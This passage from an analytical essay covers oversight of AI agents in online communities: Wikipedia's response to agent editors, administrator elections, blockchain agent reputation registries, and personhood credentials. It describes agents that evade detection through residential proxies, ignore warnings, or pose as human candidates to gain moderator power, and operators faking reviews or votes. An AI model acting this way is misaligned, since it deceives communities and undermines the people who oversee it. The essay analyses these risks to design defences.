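Good sources are a reason to keep an article, but editors also need to know whom to contact if the next 50 articles contain mistakes, so it was reasonable to ask about the operator. The agent answered with a real name, which was a problem because Wikipedia forbids editors from exposing each other's identities and nobody could tell whether the name was correct. If the operator had followed the bot policy, the agent's page would have linked to the operator's Wikipedia account, and editors could have held that person responsible without knowing their legal name.

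The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial company Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could do a decent job of adding. He called the ban an "overreaction" and disliked both the use of the string and the efforts to identify him. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what an agent does on its own.

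Jacobs would probably not have got approval for this task, because writing an article requires far more attention to context than correcting spelling. Wikipedia's guideline since 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), was also that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch. Jacobs might have had more success with an agent that listed missing subjects and possible sources for people to write up. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales similarly said that agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss but could not be trusted to edit directly.

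### Do the old bot rules cover agents?

Editors had been arguing about agents since mid-February, in a discussion that drew more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Others replied that people associate bots with speed and volume, while an agent can edit as slowly as a person. A few wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a hoax. One editor thought the answer made no practical difference, and was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could run an agent on Wikipedia undetected.

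Lebleu considered it lucky that this agent had operated openly. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It was making AI-written edits to various articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It ignored warnings, and an administrator blocked it.

TomWikiAssist's honesty made it easier to block, and other operators might conclude that their agents should lie. Bot approval can discourage this only if operators who disclose their agents have a realistic chance of getting permission for something useful. Even then, someone who wants to promote a company or a political cause would have little reason to apply.

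### The 2026 rules on AI-written text

On 20 March, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline, which Lebleu had proposed from a draft by the editor Kowal2701. It bars editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*). Editors may accept a model's basic corrections to their own writing after checking them, and may use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance.

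*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (Maiberg) reported the vote as 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) gives only the number of participants, "more than 40", which is consistent with that count. The exact count matters less than it would in an election, because Wikipedia adopts guidelines by consensus and nobody doubted the result. Editors had been working on a replacement for the November guideline since December, so TomWikiAssist didn't start the debate.

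Lebleu told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a larger scale than a person using AI. David Lovett, a veteran editor, thought the new rule still wasn't strict enough.

The guideline applies to AI-written article text even if a trusted human posts it. An agent that only moved articles between categories would still need bot approval. Another rule covers the sort of argument that wore down Fedora's installer team. Editors may strike out or collapse comments that a language model obviously generated, carwilb notes in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*.

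Wikipedia's later guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors revert a person's edits from the relevant period without reviewing each one, once they have established that the person has a history of AI use. If that person was the only significant author of an article, an administrator can delete the article if nobody objects within five days. Any editor can restore the text by checking it against its sources and taking responsibility for it.

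Suppose an agent has made 300 additions, each of which takes ten minutes to check. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours, while reverting them might take less than one. If 270 were accurate, Wikipedia would lose those until someone restored them, which is a large loss for the sake of removing 30 errors. But reverting shifts the checking from volunteers who distrust the text to whoever wants to keep it, and that person is then answerable for it, much as an operator is for a bot.

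### Choosing administrators

Administrators can delete and protect pages, block users, and grant or remove most other rights. Until 2024, an editor could become one only through an open request, which other editors discussed for a week while publicly supporting or opposing it. Few people wanted to go through this, and requests fell from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016, then averaged about 23 a year, according to Wikipedia's administrator elections page.

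Editors can now also become administrators through elections, held roughly every five months. Candidates answer questions for five days, then editors vote by secret ballot for seven days. A candidate needs at least 20 votes in support, and these must make up at least 70% of all votes for or against. If editors petition to recall an administrator, that person can stand again and needs only 55% support.

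| Election | Candidates | Elected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 35 | 11 |
| July 2025 | 17 | 9 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 6 |

The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported in November that the fifth election produced nine more administrators, but this has not ended the shortage. English Wikipedia had 448 active administrators on one day in October 2023, a record low at the time, and 411 in April 2026.

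Anyone with an extended confirmed account can vote, so 500 easy edits can earn an operator a small say in who becomes an administrator. The 70% requirement makes it harder to elect a friend than to defeat an opponent. If 200 people support a candidate and 150 oppose, an operator needs 150 fake supporters to reach 70%. But if a candidate has 300 supporters and 100 opponents, 29 fake opponents are enough to defeat them. A group might do this to block a vigilant candidate it expects to cause it trouble.

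Three CheckUsers, editors who can see the internet addresses behind accounts, look for fake voters before anyone counts the votes. HermeneuticMind's residential proxies would make fake voters harder to detect. In an open request, anyone can notice that the same 20 accounts always support each other's candidates. The secret ballot hides that pattern, though it protects honest voters from arguments with the people they oppose.

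People with enough money could organise networks of fake accounts before AI agents existed. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Jeffrey Epstein's image team ran such networks on Wikipedia to get changes past administrators.

### What voters can't see

Voters can read a candidate's edits and question the candidate, but they see only the account the candidate chooses to present. In 2009, a member of the Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that settles Wikipedia's most serious disputes, resigned after the committee learned of an earlier account that the member had never disclosed, so voters had not seen part of the candidate's past. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2023) also recalls an arbitrator who resigned in 2018 when confronted with accusations of misusing the CheckUser tool.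 The alleged misuse would have come after the election, when voters could no longer take it into account.

An agent posing as a human candidate would have a similar advantage. Its operator could have it make useful edits for years and hide its other accounts. The election is a written discussion, which suits a language model, and candidates never have to meet anyone. Experienced voters might still notice something odd, such as a candidate who never misjudges a source or loses patience, but many good human candidates will also have learned to be careful before an election.

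Elections also depend on which editors remain to vote. Bluerasberry and colleagues quote an academic paper's claim that a "cabal" of nationalist editors took control of Croatian Wikipedia by banning and blocking people, and kept control using fake accounts. Editors raised concerns about far-right propaganda there in 2013. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts every Wikipedia, eventually banned one user from all its projects and published an outside expert's report in 2021.

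A small wiki is easier for a group to take over. Serbian Wikipedia has ten active administrators, so six people acting together would form a majority, compared with 206 on English Wikipedia. On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six administrators and highly active editors of Serbian Wikipedia from all its projects. An experienced editor there told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection and held differing political views. The Foundation gave no public explanation, so other editors can't tell whether it had stopped another takeover.

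## Agent registries: reputation scores under ERC-8004

Before a Wikipedia bot can start work, its operator must explain the task and the bot must usually pass a trial, but agents that sell services to other agents often face no such check. A buyer's agent that needs a weather forecast might have only seconds to decide whether to pay a seller it has never dealt with. Under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents, it can look up feedback that others have left about the seller.

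The registries are on blockchains, public ledgers that anyone can read and, for a fee, add to. They went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are lower. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agents by October.

### What the three registries record

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and can link it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
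- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number, tags for what the number measures, and sometimes a link to further evidence.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work and would lose a deposit for reporting falsely.

ERC-8004 was designed for buyers to rely on feedback for small purchases and on validation for valuable ones. But by mid-May the validation registry was not visibly operating on these three blockchains, so buyers had only feedback.

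Anyone with a blockchain account can leave feedback on an agent, except the agent's owner and any accounts the owner has authorised to manage it. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything. Since anyone can open more accounts, an owner can praise their own agent from a new one.

An agent's entry in the identity registry is also a token that its owner can sell. Feedback is attached to the agent's ID number, so whoever buys the token also gets the agent's whole record. ERC-8004 allows this transfer, whereas Fedora revoked a contributor's privileges when someone else seemed to be using the account.

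### Averages of unlike things

The reputation registry holds feedback on each agent but no finished score. To get an agent's average, a buyer has to list the reviewers to include. According to the standard, counting everyone invites fake reviewers, and it is up to other services to work out which reviewers are reliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these services did not yet exist. The study, first published in June, covers all registrations and feedback on the three blockchains up to 13 May.

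The number in a review can represent anything the reviewer chooses, such as stars, a yes-or-no answer, a percentage or dollars of revenue. An agent with 4 stars, 100% uptime and $1,600 in revenue would have a meaningless average of 568. Averages within a single tag can be meaningless too, because reviewers may use different scales. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100.

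A single reviewer can also distort an agent's average, because the registry accepts very large positive and negative numbers. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one new record of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. A buyer who left this reviewer off the list of reviewers to count would be unaffected. The buyer therefore has to know which reviewers to trust before the score is useful, just as EigenTrust relies on pre-trusted members.

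### Who left the feedback

A new blockchain account usually needs money for fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged several reviewers as a coordinated group if their first money came from the same account, directly or through another reviewer. They also used this method to link reviewers across blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
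| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
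| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Elsewhere in the study, Xiong and colleagues report the shares left without feedback as 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, and they don't explain the discrepancy. It is too small to change the conclusion that most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no feedback from anyone outside the flagged groups.

Feedback on Moltbook was free, and under ERC-8004 it is nearly free. At the median prices, all 155,300 feedback records on the three blockchains would have cost about $620. There was also not much to steal yet. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, but that was still 259 times the cost of one record.

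### Could honest reviewers share a funder?

The test could flag two strangers as a coordinated group if they both funded their new blockchain accounts from the same cryptocurrency exchange, because the exchange's account would be the first funder of both. Xiong and colleagues ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they describe no filter for exchanges and give no error rate. They could estimate how much this affects their results by removing publicly known exchange accounts and counting again.

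The test can also miss fakes. On Base, one party funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, so the basic rule would not have grouped them. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The researchers found this group only by tracing who had operated the contract. The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore rough estimates and could be too high or too low.

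Other evidence against the feedback doesn't depend on the funding test:

- On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file when the study ended, so the registry didn't show what they did or how to reach them.
- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of the total. Almost three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70.
- Of the reviewers on Base, 93.8% had not made a single payment of the kind agents normally use, and they wrote 94.9% of the feedback.

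Some of these reviewers may have been coordinated without being dishonest. For example, a company that automatically checks thousands of agents might use 20 accounts to do it, though a simple average would then count its opinion 20 times. On Ethereum, flagged feedback tended to raise scores, as expected if owners were promoting their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, it tended to lower them by about ten points, which fits an automated rating service at least as well as self-promotion.

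### Anduin rates sellers by payments

Requiring proof of payment with each review would not stop owners from reviewing their own agents, even if the registry verified the proof, because an owner could pay the agent from another account and lose only the transaction fee. The registry currently doesn't check such proofs. On Base, 770 records came with a claimed proof, and 92.6% of them were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence.

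Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues published in November, relies on where buyers spend money rather than on reviews. The researchers did the work at Circle, the company behind USDC, a digital dollar that agents use for most of these payments. Circle would benefit if buyers came to trust such markets.

Suppose Ana's agent has spent $4 with a weather service. Ben has spent $8 there and $8 with a map service that is new to Ana, while Cho has spent $1 with each. Because Ben and Cho also use the weather service, Anduin counts their spending as evidence about the map service. The strictest version gives the map service a score of 4, because it caps scores at what Ana has spent. Another version, which predicted purchases better, counts Ana's $4 once for each of the two other customers and gives the map service an 8.

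Now Rex opens a fake map service. Rex's fake customers can pay it any amount, since the money comes back to Rex. But they count in Ana's ratings only if they have also paid the weather service, and Rex doesn't get that money back. A score of 8 therefore costs Rex at least $8, no matter how many fake customers split the payment.

Ramji and colleagues tested this on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made through x402, a system that lets agents pay websites automatically. They calculated ratings from 90 days of payments, then looked at the 813 buyers who, in the following month, tried an established seller they hadn't used before. For 22.8% of these buyers, the better-performing version put the seller they chose at the top of an average of 381 candidates. Collaborative filtering, the usual method of recommending what similar customers bought, did about as well, at 23.2%.

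The difference was in how much manipulation cost. The researchers added a fake seller to the data and calculated the cheapest way to raise its ranking.

| Attacker's goal | Collaborative filtering | Anduin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First place with all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| First place with the 79 biggest spenders | $53 | $5,490 |
| First place with the biggest spender | $1.86 | $291 |
| A place in the top 25 with all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |

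The attack would be profitable only if it brought in more than $8,259, a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in those 90 days. The biggest spender, at $12,612, is a much easier target, because an attacker could recover the $291 by capturing 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The real cost may be lower, because the attacker gets forecasts or other services for the money and might be able to use or resell them.

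Anduin's guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any seller the buyer already uses. If Rex ran the weather service honestly for a year and then opened the fake map service, the fake customers' payments would all go back to Rex. Jia Tan gained trust in the xz project in a similar way, by doing good work first.

The test also measured whether Anduin could predict a purchase, not whether the buyer was happy with it. A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings, so newcomers need some other way to start.

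### AgentValve limits the money at risk

A rating can help a buyer choose a seller, but it doesn't limit what the buyer loses if the choice is bad. In AgentValve, agents extend trust to each other in amounts of money. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can carry the full amount, as in a maximum-flow problem. The software reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the service. A good report releases it and adds direct trust equal to the payment, while a bad report destroys it.

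If honest agents have extended $10 of trust to each of two of Rex's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk with Rex at any moment, even if Rex opens 10,000 more accounts. Zhang and colleagues simulated this limit and compared it with a rule that let payments grow with the number of positive reviews. With 10,000 fake accounts, that rule put 10,000 times as much money at risk.

New sellers can buy some initial trust with a nonrefundable fee. A $20 fee lets a newcomer be trusted with up to $20 at a time, so paying it just to steal $20 would gain nothing. Replacing an abandoned identity therefore costs as much as a newcomer could steal at once.

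However, the limit applies only to a single moment, so losses can add up. If buyers don't notice that a service was bad before the deadline for reports, AgentValve releases the trust as it would after good service. Rex could then take the same $20 ten times, for a total of $200. Rex could also raise the limit before stealing by providing good service for a while.

Like EigenTrust, AgentValve needs some honest agents to start from. It can also block honest trade. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum payments, 44% of sampled payments had no possible route because the agents hadn't extended enough trust to one another. The researchers expect this to improve as the market grows.

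### A knowledge base run by agents

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, applies reputation to a different problem, which is how agents should decide what to include in a shared knowledge base. Newcomers can contribute but not review. Established agents can review, and trusted agents can also challenge entries that the group has already accepted. A new entry goes through up to three steps:

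1. If no reviewer objects within a few hours, the system accepts it.
2. If someone objects, reviewers can discuss it and then vote, with more weight for those with a better record. Nobody sees the votes until voting closes.
3. If the vote is unclear, a trusted agent decides, looking at whether the discussion was fair. A person can step in if others contest that decision.

Johnson simulated the voting with 100 agents, some of them lazy, malicious or faulty. When 40 were honest, 82.6% of the accepted entries were good, compared with 79.1% under simple majority voting. When only 25 were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding the votes helped most. When votes were visible, the share of good entries fell by more than eight percentage points, because some agents copied whichever voter had the highest reputation. Removing the reputation weights lowered the share by three to seven points.

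The simulation left out the first and third steps. It included penalties for misbehaviour, but no agent broke enough rules to receive one. It therefore gives no evidence about whether agents would punish the right members.

The number of agents was also fixed, so nobody could flood the vote with new accounts. Johnson admits this weakness in the design. Each new account has very little weight, but enough of them can outvote the trusted agents. If a trusted agent's vote counted 20 times as much as a new account's, 201 new accounts could outvote ten trusted agents. The accounts would have to spend time as newcomers first, which Johnson calls a weak barrier against a patient attacker. Johnson recommends limiting how fast people can create accounts and charging operators to register.

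Agents with more computing power can also take part more often, build reputation faster and gain more influence. Johnson knows of no rules that would prevent this. The weights would then partly reflect operators' budgets, even if every agent were honest.

### When the stake is power over people

Anduin deters an attacker who wants money, because the attack can cost more than it earns. Someone who wants to silence a critic or control an encyclopedia's account of a war may accept losing $8,259. If spending raised a member's standing, the community would also be selling its oversight powers, and wealthy members could buy the most. The same objection applies to AgentValve's entry fee.

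AgentValve's practice of reserving trust until someone reports on the result is more useful. The harm from wrongful bans can't be totaled in dollars, but a community can limit how many decisions a moderator makes before someone else checks them. For example, if a new moderator, human or agent, could have only five deletions awaiting review, a malicious one would leave the community at most five to reverse. Silence shouldn't count as approval, though it nearly does in AgentValve, and reviewers must be independent of the moderator's operator.

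Communities can also adopt Johnson's hidden votes with almost no effort. They could publish the votes after the count, whereas Wikipedia keeps its ballots secret. Hiding the votes until then would prevent members from copying each other, and publishing them afterward would let members look for accounts that always vote together. Voters might face retaliation once their votes are public, so this suits decisions about articles better than decisions about powerful colleagues.

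The registries are a poor model for accountability. An ERC-8004 entry shows which blockchain account owns an agent, which may be all a buyer needs when paying one cent for a forecast. But if an agent bans a community member, that member needs to reach a person who can reverse the ban, and the entry doesn't have to identify one.

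## Criteria for who should hold oversight power

A banned member wants to know who made the decision, why, and who can reverse it. The moderator's reputation score provides none of this information. The earlier cases suggest seven criteria to check before a community gives a person or agent power over other members.

1. Someone answers for the overseer's decisions. Matplotlib could block MJ Rathbun's account, but the agent's operator stayed anonymous and could have started another.
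2. A banned overseer would find it expensive to come back with equal standing. Jia Tan's 28 months of work, worth perhaps $73,000, met this test and still didn't deter the attack on xz.
3. The overseer is independent of the people in the dispute and of the other overseers. A group on Croatian Wikipedia reportedly banned its opponents and kept control with fake accounts, so an appeal could have gone to the same people.
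4. The overseer has a record of good decisions about other people's work. The top account on Moltbook had 235,871 karma and four posts, which is no such record.
5. Only the overseer can use the account. The one that caused trouble at Fedora had been active since 2016, according to The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora*. Whoever controlled it in May 2026 had the benefit of those ten years.
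6. The overseer gives public reasons, and members can appeal against a decision and remove the overseer. When the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six editors of Serbian Wikipedia without explanation, other editors couldn't tell whether it was right.
7. Overseers have enough time to review what comes in. Fedora's installer team did not, and the agent's patches stayed in the installer from 26 May to 2 June.

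Jia Tan would have passed most of these tests in 2023. The clearest failure would have been on the first test, because nobody could have found the person behind the name.

### Which criteria can bend?

A community can relax the requirements for a hard-to-replace account, proven skill and time to review if the power is small. An abuser gains little by hiding a post for an hour, so the threat of losing even an easily replaced account may be enough to deter abuse.

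An overseer without a record can start under supervision. An experienced moderator who spends three minutes checking each of a newcomer's first 50 decisions will need two and a half hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a new colleague. Review can come after a decision if the decision is easy to reverse, which is why Wikipedia can let ClueBot NG undo vandalism within seconds.

The other four criteria are necessary for any power whose effects members can't easily undo themselves. A skilled overseer still needs a secure account, because otherwise someone else may be using it. An appeal is worthless if the party that controls the overseer who made the decision also controls the one who hears the appeal. And if nobody is accountable for an overseer, whoever is behind it may be free to try again after the account is removed.

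Independence is the hardest of the four criteria for a small community to meet. A forum with three moderators who have been friends for years can't offer a stranger an impartial hearing. It could ask a moderator from a neighbouring forum to hear appeals, which takes little time if bans are rare.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. It would work like this:

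1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a person who hasn't already had a credential from it. The check depends on something offline, such as a passport or an appointment in person, which an AI can't fake as easily as a video call.
2. When the holder joins a forum, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows a statement is true without giving the evidence for it. The forum learns that somebody has a valid credential and hasn't used it there before.
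3. The holder gets a pseudonym that works only on that forum. The forum can recognise the holder after a ban, but the issuer and other sites can't connect the pseudonym to anything else the person does.
4. The credential expires, or the holder has to renew it, so that a thief or buyer can't use it indefinitely.

This resembles the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick suggested in 2001. One difference is that Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person online. This loosens the limit on accounts per person: if a forum accepts four issuers, one person can open four accounts and still have one left after three are banned.

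Such credentials would help most with replacement cost, because someone who has used up all of theirs can return only by stealing or buying another person's. They make the holder only partly answerable. The forum can suspend the holder but can't find them, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a person harmed by an agent couldn't use the credential to sue its operator. Suspension is probably enough when the privilege is closing questions on a forum, but some organisation should know the identity of anyone who publishes software that runs on millions of computers.

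The credentials also can't show who is using an account after it has been verified. If a service lets each holder verify many accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms," where people pass the check and then hand the accounts to AI. Even under a strict limit, a person could hand over one account. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist.

World ID, which scans people's irises, is the largest system of this kind, though Adler and colleagues didn't assess whether it meets their requirements. It had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and about 17.9 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only about 1.1 million of those were in North America, or fewer than one resident in 300, so a forum there that required World ID would lose almost all its users.

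World's co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked when they wrote their proposal, though the paper states that it does not endorse World ID. World used to attract people with cryptocurrency tokens but is now counting on companies to pay for verification (The Defiant, *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that it introduced tools for banks in October. A company that earns money from verification has a reason to encourage forums to require it even when they don't need it.

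Reddit chose a lighter approach in March 2026. Permitted automated accounts carry an [App] label, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains, and Reddit checks for a human only in selected cases. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises Reddit for checking only accounts it already suspects are bots, since anyone can buy an old account, and upvotes for two cents each. Selective checks spare most members from having to prove they are human, but they don't show whether one person controls 50 unsuspicious accounts. This is a serious problem when a community chooses moderators, though it matters little for posting.

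### Do identity checks harm pseudonymous people?

Many people have good reasons to hide their names. A member may be avoiding a violent former partner or living under a government that punishes criticism. If a forum asks such people for a passport, a data leak could put them in danger, and some will leave to avoid that risk.

A personhood credential avoids most of this because the forum never learns the holder's name. In Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, describes a similar aim of confirming that "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is".

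That only partly answers the objection. Adler and colleagues warn that people may fear exposure and keep quiet even if the cryptography works. Sites can still track users through their browsers, and a malicious site could trick them into uploading an identity document by pretending the credential needs renewing. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. About 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may find it hard to keep theirs.

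Some people also need two identities. A teacher might moderate a gardening forum under one name and discuss an illness there under another. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should sometimes have a right to several verified accounts.

The best protection is to ask for proof of identity only from people who want oversight powers. Everyone else can then post and propose changes without a check. This still excludes some good moderators, especially on forums for dissidents, where the most suitable candidates may have the most to fear. Such a forum would do better to have members who know the candidate personally vouch for them. That gives weaker protection against fake identities, but a leak of the moderators' names could lead to someone's imprisonment.

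### Identifiers that tie an agent to its operator

An agent can also carry an identifier that links it to its operator. Companies already sell such systems to control agents inside a business. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Idira, a product that Palo Alto Networks launched in May. Idira registers each agent, gives it credentials for a single task and revokes them when the task ends. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) describes other products that prompt a person to approve an agent's action with a fingerprint or a signature.

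A forum could use task-based credentials to limit an agent's powers. An agent that removes spam might receive a one-day credential that lets it hide posts, but not delete them or ban anybody. If someone stole the credential, they could only hide posts, and only until it expired.

Forums do not yet have a common standard for checking agents from different companies. The US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and invited comments on agent identity until April, according to the references in *AI Identity* (2026).

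World's AgentKit connects agents to people instead of companies. Developers with a World ID can link their agents to it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). World tested this by offering 500 hats to verified people, one each, and having their agents place the orders. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that people in four countries claimed all the hats and that running extra agents didn't get anyone extra hats. This was an easy test, since few people would pay a stranger to lend them an identity for a hat, though they might for a vote on who controls a popular program.

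An operator can also hire someone to register in the operator's place. If a ban followed, the hired person would take the blame, and the real operator would hire someone else. The identifier also doesn't show which model the agent runs.

Operators lose privacy if every site uses the same identifier. Anyone who can see the records can then follow all of a person's agents from one site to the next, and an agent that handles someone's health questions or job applications reveals a lot about them. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to an anonymous credential, which would let a site see that 20 agents belong to the same person without learning who that is. This is a good compromise for an ordinary forum, which could group the agents' votes and suspend the agents together.

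### Deposits

A deposit is money that an overseer hands over before taking up the role and loses for serious misconduct. It adds to the replacement cost, so abuse stops paying when

p × (c + D) ≥ G,

where D is the deposit. In the earlier example of a $20 account, a deposit of $980 would remove the profit.

A deposit of $980 is trivial for a company, but a volunteer may not have it. Adler and colleagues make the same complaint about paid subscriptions, which burden poorer users and don't stop the most profitable abuse. A deposit also deters careful people if they don't trust whoever decides about misconduct. A moderator with a 1% chance of losing $980 unfairly each year would lose only $9.80 on average, but few volunteers would think of it that way. The community shouldn't keep forfeited money, because that would give it a reason to find people guilty.

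Payment doesn't prove that agents are independent of one another, since one operator with $9,800 could make ten deposits. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports World's argument that one person can fund many paying agents and that public payment records may reveal what each agent does. World sells an alternative to relying on payments alone, but both points are correct.

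Deposits suit operators who want to run moderation agents as a business, since they already pay for computing and can treat the deposit as another cost. A community could refund the deposit if the agent leaves without serious complaints against it. Human volunteers shouldn't have to pay a deposit, because they are donating their time.

### Codidact's separate record for each ability

Codidact's *Coming soon* lists the work that earns each power on this question-and-answer site. A member can edit posts directly once reviewers have accepted enough of their suggested edits. To vote to put a question on hold, a member needs both well-received posts and accepted flags, which are reports of problems with posts. Members become moderators only by election or appointment.

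The system calculates a score between 0 and 1 from each kind of work. Codidact's *The technical design behind Abilities* gives the number of accepted items that a member needs to reach a score s. With r rejected items, it works out as

r × s / (1 − s) + 4 × (s − 0.5) / (1 − s).

The first part keeps the proportion of good work high, and the second sets a minimum amount. The table shows the number of accepted flags for three possible thresholds.

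| Threshold | No rejected flags | One rejected | Two rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 25 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 55 | 74 |

At the highest threshold, a member needs 19 accepted flags to offset a single rejected one, which could take years on a quiet site. In the discussion *We need to talk about Abilities*, a member complains that people with dozens of accepted flags still lack an ability because a moderator declined one flag two years earlier. Another suggests judging only recent work, requiring 95% good decisions over both the last three months and the last 30 decisions, so that old mistakes eventually stop counting and nobody can qualify in a day.

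Other members doubt that such narrow records are needed. One had the highest reputation on Codidact's physics site, with 36 answers and 21 edits, and still couldn't edit without approval. That seems excessive, since other members can reverse a bad edit. But the same member thinks the power to close questions should go to carefully chosen people, because experienced members often disagree about closing them.

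Of the four tools, this one intrudes least on members' privacy. Codidact requires no information about a member's life outside the site, although its records show in detail how the member spends time there.

Its weakness is that an agent can earn these abilities too, and can cheat to do so. An operator could post obvious spam from one account and flag it from another. Sixteen such flags would meet a threshold of 0.90 without showing any judgement. Codidact's daily limits wouldn't prevent this, because new users can submit ten flags a day and accepted flags don't count toward the limit. Testing candidates on old disputes would avoid this problem, as long as they can't look up the outcomes.

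Codidact makes correction fairly easy. Moderators can suspend one ability for a fixed time and explain why, while the member keeps the others. Someone who answers well but edits badly can therefore keep answering.

### Who gets counted in a vote on a ban?

Suppose a community has 1,000 people with one account each. Of these people, 200 also operate a total of 10,000 agents, which vote as their operators wish. Ten operators run 900 agents each, and the other 190 run the remaining 1,000.

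The vote is on whether to ban Nell, who has accused the ten largest operators of filling the site with advertising. Among the people, 480 support the ban and 520 oppose it. The supporters include 140 operators, among them the ten Nell accused, and these 140 run 9,700 agents. The 60 operators who oppose the ban run 300 agents.

| Way of counting | For the ban | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
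| One vote per account | 10,180 | 820 | Banned |
| One vote per person, plus one per operator for all their agents | 620 | 580 | Banned |
| One vote per verified person, if everyone has a credential | 480 | 520 | Not banned |
| One vote per verified person, if 70 people have none | 470 | 460 | Banned |

Counting accounts lets ten people cast 9,010 of the 11,000 votes, or 82%, in a case where they are the accused.

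Giving each operator's agents one shared vote removes most of that advantage, but operators also vote personally, so each has two votes, which is enough to change the result. The community could merge the two votes into one. That works if every operator is one person, but some will be companies. A company that registers each of its 30 teams as a separate operator would have 30 votes, while a rival that honestly registers as one operator would have one.

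Counting verified people gives the fairest result in the third row. In the last row, 60 of Nell's defenders and ten of her opponents have no credential. People who defend a critic of powerful companies might well be the most reluctant to have their eyes scanned. Operators can also inflate this count by paying people to vote.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, sets a design goal of limiting agents' votes to a fixed share of the total. With a limit of 10%, the 10,000 agents would have 111 votes between them. About 108 of those votes would support the ban, and Nell would lose by 588 to 523. Giving members heavier votes as their scores rise doesn't solve the problem either. On TopAnswers, the site in the exchange with Monica, a new member can give a post one star, and a member who has received 100 stars can give three. An operator with 900 new accounts would match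 300 of the experienced members.

Whether Nell broke a rule depends on evidence that most voters won't have read, so even a vote that counts each person exactly once can't establish it. Members should vote on who the overseers are and whether to remove them, with one vote per verified person where possible. A few overseers with no stake in the advertising can then decide Nell's case, publish their reasons and let her appeal.

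### Should agents be eligible?

Some people would give agents no oversight power. The Context reports that one commenter on the Fedora incident thinks an agent can't earn anyone's trust because it has no family to provide for and no reputation to lose. Agents don't fear bans, so bans can't deter them as they deter people. The community also loses little by excluding agents from oversight, because they can still report problems to human moderators.

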